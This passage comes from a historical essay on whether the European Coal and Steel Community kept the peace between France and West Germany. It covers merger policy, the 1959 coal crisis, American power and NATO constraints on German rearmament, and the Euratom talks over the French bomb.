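After that, the job fell to the High Authority through its power over mergers. Kaiser found in *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration* that by 1958 the Authority had dealt with 104 cases, 46 of them German, and had prohibited none. Its officials argued that larger firms would be more modern and efficient.

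August Thyssen-Hütte, a successor of Vereinigte Stahlwerke, shows how far this went. It acquired majority stakes in Niederrheinische Hütte in 1956, Deutsche Edelstahlwerke in 1957, Phoenix-Rheinrohr in 1964 and Hüttenwerk Oberhausen in 1968, according to thyssenkrupp's company history. Phoenix-Rheinrohr was itself a large successor of Vereinigte Stahlwerke. When the High Authority gave that merger its basic approval in March 1963, the two firms together employed 173,000 people and were about to become the largest privately owned steel company in Europe. A spokesman said the members had no objection to its size, according to *Big Steel Merger*, a press report on Papers Past.

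Krupp's case was more awkward, because Alfried Krupp had promised the Allies he would sell the family's coal and steel companies. Time reported that the High Authority instead allowed Krupp to buy Bochumer Verein, West Germany's biggest maker of special steel. The purchase gave Krupp the largest steelmaking capacity in Europe, at 4 million tons a year.

The old cartels came back too, under other names. The Economic History Society's *The Ruhr’s mining industry and its power struggle with the High Authority* recounts that mining companies in the Ruhr went on selling their coal together but avoided calling the arrangement a cartel. Steel producers formed an export cartel in 1953, the first year of the common market, and Monnet decided that the treaty did not forbid it. Inside the Community, the High Authority in 1966 tolerated a steel cartel that Kaiser calls obviously illegal. Soon afterwards,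 Time's *West Germany* described 29 German steelmakers coordinating their sales and investments through four regional cartels.

Kaiser traces this leniency to the High Authority's officials and advisers, many of whom had spent their careers in cartels and considered them the normal way to run a steel industry. Hermann Dehnen, the director for coal in the High Authority's market division, had worked for the German coal cartel from 1933 to 1945. Monnet disliked cartels and kept obvious industry lobbyists off the High Authority itself, but the industry largely controlled the hiring of experts for the departments below it.

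None of this amounts to rearmament, because a merger does not itself produce more armour. The new firms were also large mainly by German standards. Thyssen bought Rheinstahl in the 1970s, and in 1971 the two had together made 31.7 percent of West Germany's crude steel but only 12.7 percent of the Six's, according to the Official Journal of the European Communities (1974). Enforcement also eventually became tougher. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 February 1994* (1994) fined steel beam producers for fixing prices and exchanging confidential information.

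The mergers still support this case because the High Authority, not the governments, was responsible for allowing them. French officials had treated the concentration of Ruhr industry as a danger since 1945, and the treaty gave a supranational body full power to prevent it, but the High Authority chose not to use that power. In August 1997, less than fifty years after the Allies stopped dismantling the August Thyssen works in Duisburg, the European Commission raised no objection when Thyssen and Krupp-Hoesch combined (*Fall Nr. IV/M.925*, 1997).

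### The coal crisis of 1959

By the late 1950s Western Europe had too much coal. Cheap oil was replacing it, and falling freight rates made American coal cheaper than much of what the Community mined. Paul Finet, then president of the High Authority, reported that pithead stocks had risen from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958. Belgium, whose mines were old and expensive to run, was hit hardest.

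The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, which would have allowed it to limit each firm's production and restrict imports. The ministers voted in Strasbourg on 14 May 1959. Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, reported that they split three to three, with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in favour. If either France or West Germany had changed sides, the plan would have passed.

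Each government had its own reason to refuse. West Germany feared a move towards a planned economy, and its economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, preferred to tax imported coal and competing fuels. Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. French officials hinted that they might disobey an order to cut production, which would help the Belgians by "exporting unemployment into France", as Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* put it. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, said that a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms, although the treaty gave it that power.

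Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community, so the ministers agreed to help Belgium alone. They increased a fund for miners on short time from $2 million to $5 million and let the Belgian government subsidise its coal. Alter and Steinberg call the vote "in some ways" the death knell of the Community.

France's vote is the most revealing. France had long campaigned to limit what the Ruhr could produce, but when it could have joined three other members in setting a legal ceiling, it voted no because the ceiling would also have applied to French mines. Equal rules had made joint control acceptable to West Germany, but they also gave France a reason not to use it. That may have mattered little by 1959 if French ministers no longer saw Ruhr coal as a threat, but in that case their fear had ended before the High Authority ever limited German production.

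The High Authority kept some real power over the governments. When they could not agree in 1963 on how far to protect the Community from cheap foreign steel, it issued two recommendations that set a minimum tariff of 9 percent. The French government complained about the supranational method, according to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*.

### The quotas of the 1980s and the end of the treaty

Steel went into a much deeper slump in 1974. Prices inside the Community fell by 40 percent in the first year, and export prices by half. The Commission, which had inherited the High Authority's powers, first tried voluntary measures. From 1977 Étienne Davignon, the commissioner in charge, added minimum prices and production limits, and allowed aid to firms only if they cut capacity. Many firms cheated. Some gave secret rebates, and others delivered more steel than ordered and pretended the extra was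 a mistake. The Commission fined about twenty of them in 1978 and 1979.

After another price war, the Council finally declared a manifest crisis in the early 1980s. The Commission imposed compulsory quotas on about 80 percent of all steel products, and for several years it managed the market much as a cartel would. This was the most control any Community body ever had over steel.

Alter and Steinberg explain why governments agreed to what they had refused in 1959. National rescues had been expensive and had failed, and everyone now accepted that capacity had to shrink permanently. Ministers were happy to let officials in Brussels take the blame for closures. They could also hand over unusual powers without worrying that the Commission would keep them forever, because the treaty would expire in 2002. Only West Germany opposed compulsory quotas, and it gave way in return for a promise to phase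 out state aid.

Even then, governments cooperated only in part. France nationalised its steel firms to save them while the Commission was trying to limit subsidies, and Italy spent heavily on its state-owned producers. The economist Kent Jones believes that firms stopped cheating on prices only when higher costs made the official prices worth charging.

When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked for the same treatment, but most governments now favored free markets and refused. The Commission announced in March 1991 that the treaty would lapse on schedule. By 1994 it had stopped making investment loans to the industry, and other Community rules took over the treaty's remaining functions. The treaty expired in July 2002, with little public notice.

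### Haas's prediction against the record

Haas had expected firms and unions to organise around the new institutions, shift some of their loyalty to them, and press for common rules in other industries.

Interest groups did organise, and steel firms dominated the Consultative Committee. Kaiser found that the High Authority in effect let the committee decide how to share out research money. But the firms kept the habits of the prewar cartels and used the Community to pursue aims they already had. For a long time the money went to national projects roughly in proportion.

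Firms and governments brought 226 coal and steel cases to the Court between 1953 and 1963, so in those years they clearly thought the common rules worth fighting over. From 1964 to 1969 the average fell to 5.5 cases a year. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority was by then making little policy that anyone would bother to contest.

Slumps tested firms' loyalty most, because the common rules would then hurt them. In 1959 and again after 1974, firms turned first to their own governments, which usually helped. The 1980s fit Haas's account better, because steel producers by then bargained with the Commission over quotas through a European association, Eurofer. Many observers expected this habit to last, but it ended with the quotas. The firms that asked for help in the 1990s wanted public support and did not much care whether it came from Brussels or their own governments.

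The creation of the European Economic Community in 1958 still looks like the spread that Haas predicted, but Gillingham denies that it was. In *The European Coal and Steel Community* (1995), a chapter in a book edited by Barry Eichengreen, he writes that the idea of success in one sector triggering success in the next "has no basis in historical fact". That is probably too strong, since the negotiators used the coal and steel treaty as their model. Gillingham is more convincing about the cause, because firms and unions in coal and steel did not push their governments into a general common market.

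Alter and Steinberg suggest an explanation that almost reverses Haas's, in which integration spread partly because the first attempt was weak. The High Authority had often tolerated governments breaking the rules, and the Council had shown that it could restrain it. Ministers may therefore have been more willing to sign further treaties, having learned that a supranational body would not do much they disliked. Alter and Steinberg present this as a possibility and have no direct evidence that ministers reasoned this way, but it fits the weaker powers that the Six gave the new Commission.

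### The shortage that never came

Alter and Steinberg argue that the founders designed the pool for a situation that never arose. If so, weak enforcement need not mean that they designed it badly. In 1950 governments feared a shortage of coal and steel in which West Germany, with the best coke and the largest mills, could decide how quickly its neighbours recovered. Many of the treaty's rules make sense as a response to that danger. Equal access, published prices and rationing all protect a buyer who has no other supplier.

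Within a few years, buyers had other suppliers. Steel sold easily in the 1950s but was never critically scarce, and Kaiser thinks Europe's steelmakers might have faced a glut as early as 1950 if the Korean War had not raised demand. Shipping became cheaper and American coking coal became plentiful, so French mills could do without some of the Ruhr coke that had been France's main economic reason for the pool. German industry could not dominate the European market. Once governments no longer feared shortages or German dominance, they preferred to protect their own firms, and the High Authority had no allies when it tried to stop them.

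The claim about German dominance appears to conflict with Gillingham's findings. According to the summary of his book, the pool left behind an industry "still dominated by the giant producers of the Ruhr" (Gillingham). Both can be right if they mean different things by dominance. The Ruhr firms became very large again, but they could not cut French industry off from coke or steel, because France could buy elsewhere and had built up its own mills.

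The pool's protection against a German stranglehold seems never to have been seriously tested, because cheap American coal and lower freight rates would have weakened Germany's position under any treaty. The treaty may still have deterred German producers from withholding coal, since they knew that the High Authority could ration it.

### Whether an unused power can reassure

Gillingham wrote that the Community's economic impact was slight and that few of its policies had any demonstrable effect, but he conceded that the Schuman Plan had ended the contest for control of heavy industry, which had wrecked every large attempt to reorganise the Continent since 1918. *Revisiting John Gillingham, Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945-1955* (Hoerber, 2017) summarises his argument that the plan turned the French policy of holding Germany down into a partnership, and so removed the main cause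 of conflict in Europe. One chapter of Gillingham's book describes the pool as a "treaty settlement".

Without a general peace treaty, France and West Germany still had matters to settle. France got a legal right to buy in the Ruhr on equal terms, and West Germany exchanged the Ruhr Authority for a common one. Such a settlement can work like an agreed border, which needs fewer guards once both countries accept where it runs. It hardly depends on whether Belgian mills stick to their price lists.

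Most of the evidence about weak enforcement does not undermine this reply, because it never relied on enforcement. The reply also fits what France did later. A government that still thought of the Ruhr as an arsenal would have fought the mergers much harder and might have welcomed a ceiling on German coal in 1959. But this is a much smaller claim than Schuman's, which was that war would become "materially impossible". If the pool worked as a settlement, it removed only one of the two governments' reasons for war, and that reason could in principle have returned.

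Alter and Steinberg go a little further and say that the Community's assurance about Germany "remained politically important" despite everything that went wrong. Unused powers can give such an assurance as long as people believe they would work. In 1952 French politicians had some grounds for believing this, because they had a treaty, a High Authority under a French president, and the right to inspect German firms' books. Rationing was never tested, because no shortage occurred.

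The High Authority's powers may have reassured France during the first few years, when the country was giving up its older controls, but they cannot explain why it stayed calm after those powers had visibly failed. By the end of 1954, anyone who followed the steel trade knew that firms ignored the price rules, and after May 1959 everyone knew that governments could refuse quotas in a real emergency. If French confidence had rested on the High Authority's strength, these failures should have alarmed the French government, which instead helped to cause the second one. The quotas of the 1980s show that a neglected power can be revived, though only after all the governments concerned had come to want it.

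The Community's weakness made it easier for governments to accept, but also left it unable to restrain a West Germany that wanted to arm alone. It could serve as a peace settlement only if West Germany had no such wish or something else stopped it. Hoerber reports that Gillingham found that condition outside the pool, in the Cold War. He thought integration could succeed only then, when Paris and Berlin were no longer at the centre of world politics and the threat of nuclear war had made their old feud look small.

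## The case that American power and the Atlantic alliance kept the peace

Some historians think that the Cold War, which Gillingham treated as a condition for the pool's success, almost entirely explains why France and West Germany stayed at peace. On this view, peace held because both countries feared the Soviet Union, because American troops remained in West Germany, and because the Western powers limited the new German army, none of which depended on pooling coal and steel.

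The American historian Marc Trachtenberg has developed this case furthest. In *A Constructed Peace*, he argues that the central issue of the Cold War was the German question, above all whether West Germany would have nuclear weapons, and that a fairly stable peace took shape only once that was resolved. The book is mainly about peace between the Soviet Union and the West. Peace between France and West Germany was a by-product, since the arrangements that protected Western Europe from the Soviet Union also left West Germany unable to threaten France.

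### How protection against Moscow also covered Germany

In the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, the United States, Canada and ten European countries, including France, promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. West Germany was not a member, but American, British and French troops already occupied it.

Creswell and Trachtenberg (2003), in *France and the German Question, 1945–1955*, explain why the more perceptive French leaders thought the Atlantic alliance would also protect them from Germany. West Germany was only part of the old country, with Soviet forces across its eastern border, and only the Western powers could protect it. Those powers wanted to keep Europe as it was, so a West German government that tried to change it by force would lose their protection. As long as Soviet troops stayed in the east, American troops would stay in the west.

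If West Germany had secretly built 2,000 tanks in 1955, the coal and steel treaty could not have stopped it. But to use them against France, it would have had to attack an ally of the United States with many American soldiers on its own soil and the Soviet army across its eastern border. The tanks would have been useless against France even if nobody had noticed them being built.

The years after the First World War seem to support the argument. In 1919 Britain and the United States promised to defend France against Germany, but the US Senate never approved the American treaty and the British promise lapsed with it. Schuker (2000) writes in *Deutschland und Frankreich* that a defensive alliance against Germany remained the main concern of French foreign policy. France bought Ruhr coal after both wars, but the Americans stayed in Europe only after the second.

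Much else had changed by 1950, including the division of Germany and the scale of its defeat. In *The Rules-Based International Order*, Trachtenberg (2025) himself warns against assuming that American leadership must account for the difference just because America withdrew before the disasters of the 1930s and stayed during the good decades after 1945.

### How much French leaders feared Germany

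Creswell and Trachtenberg argue that French leaders worried more about the Soviet Union than about Germany as early as 1945. If so, they had less need of a coal and steel pool to reassure them about Germany. In April 1945, before the war in Europe had ended, de Gaulle told the American ambassador that Russia might well take over the whole continent. That September Georges Bidault, the foreign minister, called the German danger a "convenient myth". Creswell and Trachtenberg think France kept demanding the separation of the Rhineland and the Ruhr long after its leaders had stopped believing they would get it, because the demand gave them a respectable reason to block a central German government. French leaders expected the Soviet Union to dominate such a government, but could not say so openly while Communists sat in the French cabinet.

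Much of this evidence comes from conversations with American diplomats, and French ministers who needed American help had good reason to stress the Soviet threat to them. The French calculations of 1945 about how much coal and steel Germany would lose also seem too detailed to have been a pretext. Creswell and Trachtenberg do not deny that France had a German problem. They are more persuasive about 1948 and after, when French actions began to match what ministers said in private. In March 1949 André François-Poncet, a senior French official, told the Americans that Schuman wanted to abolish military government in West Germany and replace it with a small Allied commission. Washington took up the idea, and it became the basis of the Allied High Commission.

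### Acheson asks France to lead

By the autumn of 1949 the Americans wanted West Germany tied to its neighbours quickly. Acheson (1949) wrote in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to the US Embassy in Paris* on 19 October that West Germany was already taking a nationalist turn and that there was little time to reverse it. He said the key to integration was "in French hands", because only France could bring West Germany into Western Europe. In return he offered American support and "every safeguard we can reasonably be asked to provide".

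In the telegram, Acheson also said that the Europeans should set a timetable for creating supranational bodies that could decide without unanimity, and that anything without "some merger of sovereignty" would fall short. The United States would not join these bodies, and he accepted that Britain might not either. He refused to let American officials circulate a detailed plan by their colleague Richard Bissell. He thought that if they did and the Europeans then failed to act, it would look like a failure of American policy, and that institutions would last only if they were created by the countries that had to live with them.

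Eleven days later, in *Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman (30 October 1949)*, Acheson (1949) listed the controls already in place: a Military Security Board, bans and limits on certain industries, the Ruhr Authority and the Allies' reserved powers. He did not think these were enough, and believed a Germany that wanted to belong to Western Europe would be a stronger safeguard. He thought the parties then in power in Bonn were as friendly as any the Allies were likely to get, and that the Allies had given such parties too little support in the 1920s. He proposed giving the Germans some political credit before they had fully earned it, and argued that the Allies could take this risk because they could still fall back on their powers. But he wrote that America "cannot give the lead".

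The letter suggests admitting West Germany to international organisations and interfering less in its domestic affairs, but neither text proposes a pool of coal and steel. The pooling plan was therefore French, though Schuman knew six months before announcing it that Washington wanted a French initiative and would support one.

### McCloy and Bowie in the treaty talks

Although the United States had no seat at the negotiations, it had an army in Germany and, with Britain and France, could reorganise German industry by decree. McCloy, the American high commissioner, used that power to press Adenauer and the Ruhr industrialists until they accepted the break-up of the big firms in March 1951, a month before the Six signed the treaty.

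Monnet asked Robert Bowie, McCloy's general counsel, who had taught competition law at Harvard, to draft the articles on cartels and mergers. Lagrange, who later became the Court's advocate general, rewrote them in French legal style, and they became Articles 65 and 66.

American pressure therefore helped put the provisions the Ruhr firms most disliked into the treaty. Once the Americans stopped pressing, the High Authority let the firms merge again. Those who believe that American power mattered most can cite both facts as evidence.

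### What West Germany gained

For Adenauer, the coal and steel talks were the first large negotiation in which West Germany took part as an equal. The treaty ended the special controls on the Ruhr but left the occupation in place. The Western powers agreed in 1952 to end it, on condition that a treaty creating a European army also came into force, so West Germany's full equality depended on its contributing soldiers.

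Monnet worried that if the Allies needed a German army, Bonn could set its own terms for joining Western defence and might lose interest in the pool. Creswell and Trachtenberg quote him telling a colleague in October 1950 that "if we rearm, there is no longer a Schuman Plan". The remark shows that he thought Bonn valued a place in Western defence more than a share in running the steel market. He wanted to shelve the question of rearmament until the coal and steel treaty had been signed.

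### From Korea to the Paris Agreements

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Germany was also divided between a communist state and a Western one, and many in the West feared it would be next.

In September, at a conference in New York, the United States asked its allies to accept German units as part of a package that included more American divisions and an American supreme commander in Europe. Creswell and Trachtenberg show from the records that Schuman accepted the principle, though many historians write that he flatly refused. He told the British and Americans that it would be illogical to defend Germany without a German contribution, and that this was "really only a question of timing". He was willing to make a secret agreement, but Acheson wanted a public one.

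French ministers had several reasons to wait. Schuman said that only a minority in France understood how much Germany mattered to Western defence. An early request would also strengthen Bonn's bargaining position in the coal and steel talks. Above all, French officials feared that the Soviet Union might attack before the West was strong enough to resist. In December Moscow announced that it "would not tolerate" a West German army.

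France had made a counter-offer in October, when René Pleven, the prime minister, proposed a European army under a European defence minister, with soldiers from the six countries negotiating over coal and steel. Monnet and several others who had worked on the coal and steel plan drafted the proposal. German troops would serve in small units inside mixed divisions, so West Germany would have soldiers but no army of its own.

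The Six signed a treaty creating this European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. It would have gone much further than the coal and steel treaty, which gave the High Authority no control over the weapons made from steel. Under Article 107, anyone in the six countries making weapons for war would have needed a licence from the common executive. In "strategically exposed" areas, which in practice meant West Germany, the most dangerous weapons would also have required the unanimous agreement of the governments.

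The treaty never took effect. West Germany and the three Benelux countries approved it, but successive French governments hesitated to put it to a vote. The plan would have merged most of France's own army in Europe into the common force while Britain kept its forces separate. By 1954 Stalin was dead and the fighting in Korea had stopped. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the treaty by voting 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate. Pierre Mendès France's government had not staked its survival on the vote.

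A week before the vote, Mendès France had already described a replacement to the British. It would be a looser group of the Six and Britain, "a little box within the big NATO box". West Germany would have a national army, but within both this group and NATO.

The American government disliked this. John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor, had strongly wanted the Defence Community and said that any substitute would be "a makeshift at best". He privately wondered whether the United States should disengage from Europe. After a conference in London settled the main terms, he told colleagues that "we cannot always force people to do things they don't want to do". The governments signed the final agreements in Paris on 23 October 1954. In May 1955 the occupation ended and West Germany joined NATO, though the Allies kept their rights over Berlin and German reunification.

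The episode suggests that American control had limits. In 1950 the United States had first threatened to withhold combat troops unless Europe accepted German rearmament at once, and Trachtenberg notes that this threat failed too. American troops made France safer, but they did not let Washington choose the institutions through which Europeans cooperated.

### Which body constrained the new German army

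West Germany recruited its first soldiers in 1955 and introduced conscription in 1956, while the coal and steel treaty was in force. The High Authority had no say over how many soldiers the country had, what weapons they carried or who commanded them. Its steel figures would have shown little of the build-up, because many of the army's first tanks were American.

The limits came from other agreements:

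- **Numbers.** The Paris Agreements turned a 1948 defence pact between Britain, France and the Benelux countries into the Western European Union, and added West Germany and Italy. It took over the Defence Community's ceilings, which gave West Germany twelve divisions. Any increase needed every member's consent.
- **Weapons.** At the London conference Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It would also not make long-range missiles, strategic bombers or large warships unless the Union's council agreed by a two-thirds majority, after a request from NATO's commander.
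- **Inspection.** A new Agency for the Control of Armaments checked stocks and visited factories on the mainland of Europe.
- **Command.** West Germany placed its combat forces under NATO's supreme commander, who has always been an American.
- **Use of force.** West Germany promised never to use force to reunify the country or change its borders. The United States, Britain and France declared that a government that broke such a commitment would lose its right to their protection.

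These rules addressed war much more directly than anything in the coal and steel treaty, and they abandoned the equality Monnet had insisted on. Adenauer's promise on atomic weapons applied only to West Germany, and France went on to build a bomb. West Germany accepted the unequal terms in exchange for an army, an alliance and the end of the occupation.

The inspections were weaker than they looked. The Agency had to arrange visits to private firms in advance because a convention to protect the firms' legal rights never came into force. Adenauer's promise covered only production on German soil, so it did not forbid West Germany to buy atomic weapons or help make them elsewhere. The German historian Wolfgang Krieger dates West Germany's renunciation of the nuclear option to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

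Of these constraints, command and dependence probably mattered most. A government planning to attack France could have evaded inspectors for a while, but withdrawing its army from an American-led command while the Soviet Union watched would have been much harder.

### The settlement of 1963

The promise of 1954 did not settle whether West Germany would have nuclear weapons. Trachtenberg says President Eisenhower wanted the Europeans eventually to defend themselves, and that Adenauer and de Gaulle liked the idea. But to stand up to the Soviet Union alone, Western Europe would have needed West Germany to have nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders found this unacceptable, and moves towards it might have led to war.

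The two sides reached a tacit understanding while John F. Kennedy was president. West Germany would stay non-nuclear, and the Soviet Union would live with the status quo in Europe, especially around West Berlin. Because a non-nuclear West Germany could not defend itself, American forces would have to remain. Schuker dates the settlement to 1963 and treats that year's Limited Test Ban Treaty as its symbol. According to Trachtenberg, the West German government accepted the arrangement reluctantly, because it feared what the United States might do if it refused.

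This is a strong explanation of why the Cold War in Europe did not become a real war. It explains less about France and West Germany, which had been on good terms for years by 1963. They had even settled their dispute over the Saar, which France let join West Germany in 1957 after its voters rejected a separate European status in 1955. Schuker gives a broader explanation, crediting NATO and the European Economic Community together with solving the two countries' old problems of security and economic cooperation in the 1950s.

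### Rosato on the pool as an alliance against Moscow

Trachtenberg thinks institutions mattered much less than political interests. In *Europe United* (2010), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato also emphasizes power, but uses it to explain why the institutions exist. He argues that France and West Germany built the European Community to balance against the Soviet Union and against each other.

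In this account, no West European country could match the Soviet Union alone, so they had to combine their economies, which raised the question of who would control the result. A country far stronger than the rest could have led, but France and West Germany were too evenly matched for that, and each feared that the other would gain more from working together. A central authority that neither controlled let them combine without either submitting to the other. If this account is right, one would expect voting rules like the treaty's, under which the other four governments could outvote France or West Germany but not both.

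Rosato can explain something that the guarantee alone does not. Monnet's papers also give Rosato some support, since in them Monnet treats the Cold War as the great danger of 1950. But Schuman's Declaration does not mention the Soviet Union, and the pool was a poor way to build strength against it, since governments went on protecting their own steel firms. If the six countries had urgently wanted to combine their strength, we would expect them to have pooled more than they did. European integration also went further after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, as most of the Community's members went on to adopt a common currency.

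### Why a supranational pool?

American protection made it safe for France to let West Germany recover, but it would also have allowed France to choose something much more modest than the Coal and Steel Community, such as a long-term coal contract or a committee of ministers, perhaps with Britain as a member. Britain faced the same Soviet Union under the same American guarantee, and refused to join the Community.

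The political scientist Craig Parsons has tried to measure how much ideas shaped such choices. *Showing Ideas as Causes* (Parsons 2002) looks mainly at the Economic Community of 1958 and at France, the only large state that insisted on the supranational form. The French disagreed about that form within parties, ministries, industries and regions. If economic or strategic pressures had dictated the choice, people in the same position, such as two deputies from the same party and region, should have agreed. Parsons concludes that France had other workable options and took the supranational one because the leaders who happened to be in charge believed in it when many of their natural allies did not. His *A Certain Idea of Europe* extends the argument over fifty years and describes the European Union as the project of an elite minority that gradually won.

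A few people drew up the coal and steel plan in secret. With another foreign minister, France might well have gone to London in May 1950 to ask for more coke instead.

Acheson's telegram weakens this a little, since the United States, the most powerful government in the West, had asked for a merger of sovereignty the previous October. But American support did not decide the matter, because Washington pressed far harder for the European Defence Community and failed. The Defence Community's defeat in 1954 fits Parsons's account, since by then Schuman had left the foreign ministry and Mendès France preferred a looser arrangement. It also fits a simpler explanation, that countries give up control of steel more easily than control of their armies.

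A second reply to the case for American power is that American troops did not make German recovery acceptable to French voters, who could see that the troops were there to face the Russians. Creswell and Trachtenberg show repeatedly that French ministers accepted German recovery in private years before they could defend it in public. Bidault told the Americans in 1947 that France would have to go along with them eventually, but that the average Frenchman could not yet do so. The pool let ministers point to a common authority over German mines, headed by a Frenchman, as what France got in return for letting the Ruhr grow.

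It is hard to judge from the votes how much this helped. The Assembly accepted a German army on 30 December 1954, more than two years after the pool began operating, but only by 287 votes to 260. With a majority that narrow, any reassurance may have mattered. The newest was Britain's promise that autumn to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the Continent for as long as most of its partners in the Western European Union wanted them there.

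## What Euratom pooled and what France kept out

After the French Assembly rejected the European army in August 1954, supporters of integration needed something else for the Six to share. By the spring of 1955 many had settled on atomic energy. The 1957 treaty gave the new Community legal ownership of bomb materials, a stronger right than the High Authority ever had over coal or steel, but it left France free to make a bomb.

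### Why atomic energy looked like the next coal and steel

Atomic energy, like coal and steel, could serve both civilian industry and war. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. An enrichment plant raises that proportion. Slightly enriched uranium is a good reactor fuel, and highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. A reactor running on natural uranium produces plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or make a bomb. Under the Euratom treaty, plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium are "special fissile material".

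The industry was also so new that few people had anything to lose from pooling it. In February 1955 Monnet, still president of the High Authority, proposed a separate atomic community that would be purely peaceful and treat all its members alike (Skogmar 1999, *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*).

Hopes for atomic power were high. Energy cost about twice as much in Western Europe as in the United States, and since December 1953 President Eisenhower had been offering other countries help with civilian reactors through his Atoms for Peace programme. In June 1955 the foreign ministers of the Six, meeting at Messina in Sicily, predicted an atomic industrial revolution far greater than that of the past hundred years. American officials had been more cautious in April, telling a visitor from the High Authority that atomic power would not pay its way for a considerable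 time.

France and West Germany each lacked something a nuclear programme needed. The French programme was about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of America's. France had uranium and reactors but no enrichment plant. Such plants were so large that in 1956 the American ones used about 12 percent of the electricity generated in the United States. France had asked Britain for enrichment technology at the end of 1954, but Britain refused because the Americans objected. West Germany had no uranium, and the occupation had kept it out of nuclear work for ten years.

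The French foreign minister, Antoine Pinay, suggested to Adenauer in April 1955 that their countries build an enrichment plant together. Adenauer avoided answering, but without first asking German scientists or industrialists, he agreed to cooperate on peaceful atomic energy.

### Monnet's plan for a purely peaceful pool

After leaving the High Authority in 1955, Monnet brought together political parties and trade unions from the six countries to press for integration. In a resolution of 18 January, the Action Committee for the United States of Europe (1956) said that an industry producing atomic energy "will inevitably be able to produce bombs". The Committee therefore wanted the Community to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, under a "water-tight" system of control.

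Under a joint declaration that the Action Committee adopted on the same day, a European commission would buy all nuclear fuel that the six countries produced or imported, and would own it throughout its processing. The commission would also have to approve every nuclear installation before anyone built or ran it. Because all the fuel would belong to a body with only peaceful purposes, no member government, including France's, could lawfully get material for a bomb.

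The plan divided West Germans. Economics minister Erhard and most of industry saw it as a French attempt to impose state planning, and preferred to work with the more advanced British and Americans. Franz-Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs, made the same arguments in public but admitted privately that he also wanted to keep the option of a German bomb. The Social Democrats supported Monnet's version because it would rule out nuclear weapons for both France and West Germany.

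### France refuses to give up the bomb

France had no atomic bomb in 1955, but its government had approved secret studies for one at the end of 1954 and set aside secret funds the following May. In March 1955 the National Defence Committee, made up of the ministers and generals responsible for defence, ruled out a European nuclear force. It also concluded that France could not afford full civilian and military programmes on its own, and asked the foreign minister to seek a European atomic organisation.

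French supporters of a bomb therefore had their own reasons for wanting Euratom. CVCE's *Euratom and France's military plans* explains that if the other five countries helped pay for French civilian work, France could spend more of its own money on weapons. The French atomic energy commission hoped above all for a jointly financed enrichment plant. The commission's head, Pierre Guillaumat, wanted the military programme to take priority.

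Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, chaired the committee preparing the new treaties, whose members could not agree on what to say about weapons. On 26 April 1956 he sent the other five foreign ministers a personal proposal (Spaak, 1956, *Lettre de Paul-Henri Spaak aux ministres des Affaires étrangères allemand, français, italien*). He suggested that all six states renounce making nuclear weapons, including small ones such as atomic shells, for a fixed period. During that period, only a unanimous vote of the ministers could lift the ban. Afterwards, a state could make weapons if at least two other members agreed.

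Spaak also proposed that Euratom supply fuel for an approved weapons programme and inspect it like any other. If fuel ran short, the state concerned would have to take what it needed from its civilian share, unless all the ministers voted to give it more. Members could still receive nuclear weapons from other countries, because the promise covered only manufacture. Spaak warned that leaving some members free to use nuclear material for weapons could make the whole system useless.

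Accounts of this compromise differ. CVCE dates it to May 1955, eleven months before the date on the letter. Skogmar describes a five-year ban on tests, but the letter gives no length. The figure may come from Dulles, the American secretary of state, who in February 1956 suggested a pause of "say five years" to the French ambassador and the president of the High Authority.

The French government accepted the moratorium as a basis for talks, then narrowed it. Guy Mollet, the Socialist leader who had joined Monnet's committee, had become prime minister early that year. In July his government assured the French Assembly that the moratorium would only bar France from testing a bomb for four or five years. France did not expect to have one ready sooner, so the promise would not delay its work on the bomb. The Assembly then voted for Euratom by 332 to 181.

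### German objections and American wishes

West Germany argued that Euratom's inspections had to cover military plants as well as civilian ones, because otherwise French officials could learn about German technology while keeping their own hidden by calling it military. According to CVCE, the Germans also feared that France's partners would indirectly help its weapons research. Adenauer had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on German soil, but he had not agreed to West Germany being treated as inferior under a second treaty.

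The American government also wanted strict rules. It hoped that Euratom would tie West Germany to the West, and it preferred one strong inspection system to six national ones. In a message to its embassies in May 1956, the State Department set only one condition for American help, which was that Euratom control nuclear fuel as completely as if it owned the fuel.

Washington was much more careful about the French bomb. Dulles favoured a moratorium, but American diplomats had orders to tell the Europeans that the matter was theirs to decide. Douglas Dillon, the ambassador in Paris, had warned that French voters and deputies would reject any treaty they believed the United States was using to disarm France. Monnet gave the same warning. The Americans also remembered that heavy pressure had failed to save the European army.

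American officials refused to share their enrichment technology. Instead, in February 1956 Eisenhower offered to supply other countries with 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for power and research, and in November the US Atomic Energy Commission published low prices for it. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans were selling cheaply to raise prices later. The offer greatly weakened the case for a European enrichment plant, the part of the pool the French most wanted.

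### The bargain over the common market

The same negotiators were also discussing a general customs union, the common market. West Germany wanted it much more than Euratom, while many French politicians feared that their industry could not compete. France wanted to settle Euratom first, and so did the Americans, who thought the common market might take years. West Germany insisted on settling both together because it suspected that France would lose interest in the common market once it had Euratom.

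At Venice in May 1956 France accepted that the two treaties belonged together, but by October the talks were close to collapse. CVCE's *Historical context* attributes their survival to the settlement of the Saar dispute between France and West Germany and to the Suez crisis, in which the United States made France and Britain stop their attack on Egypt.

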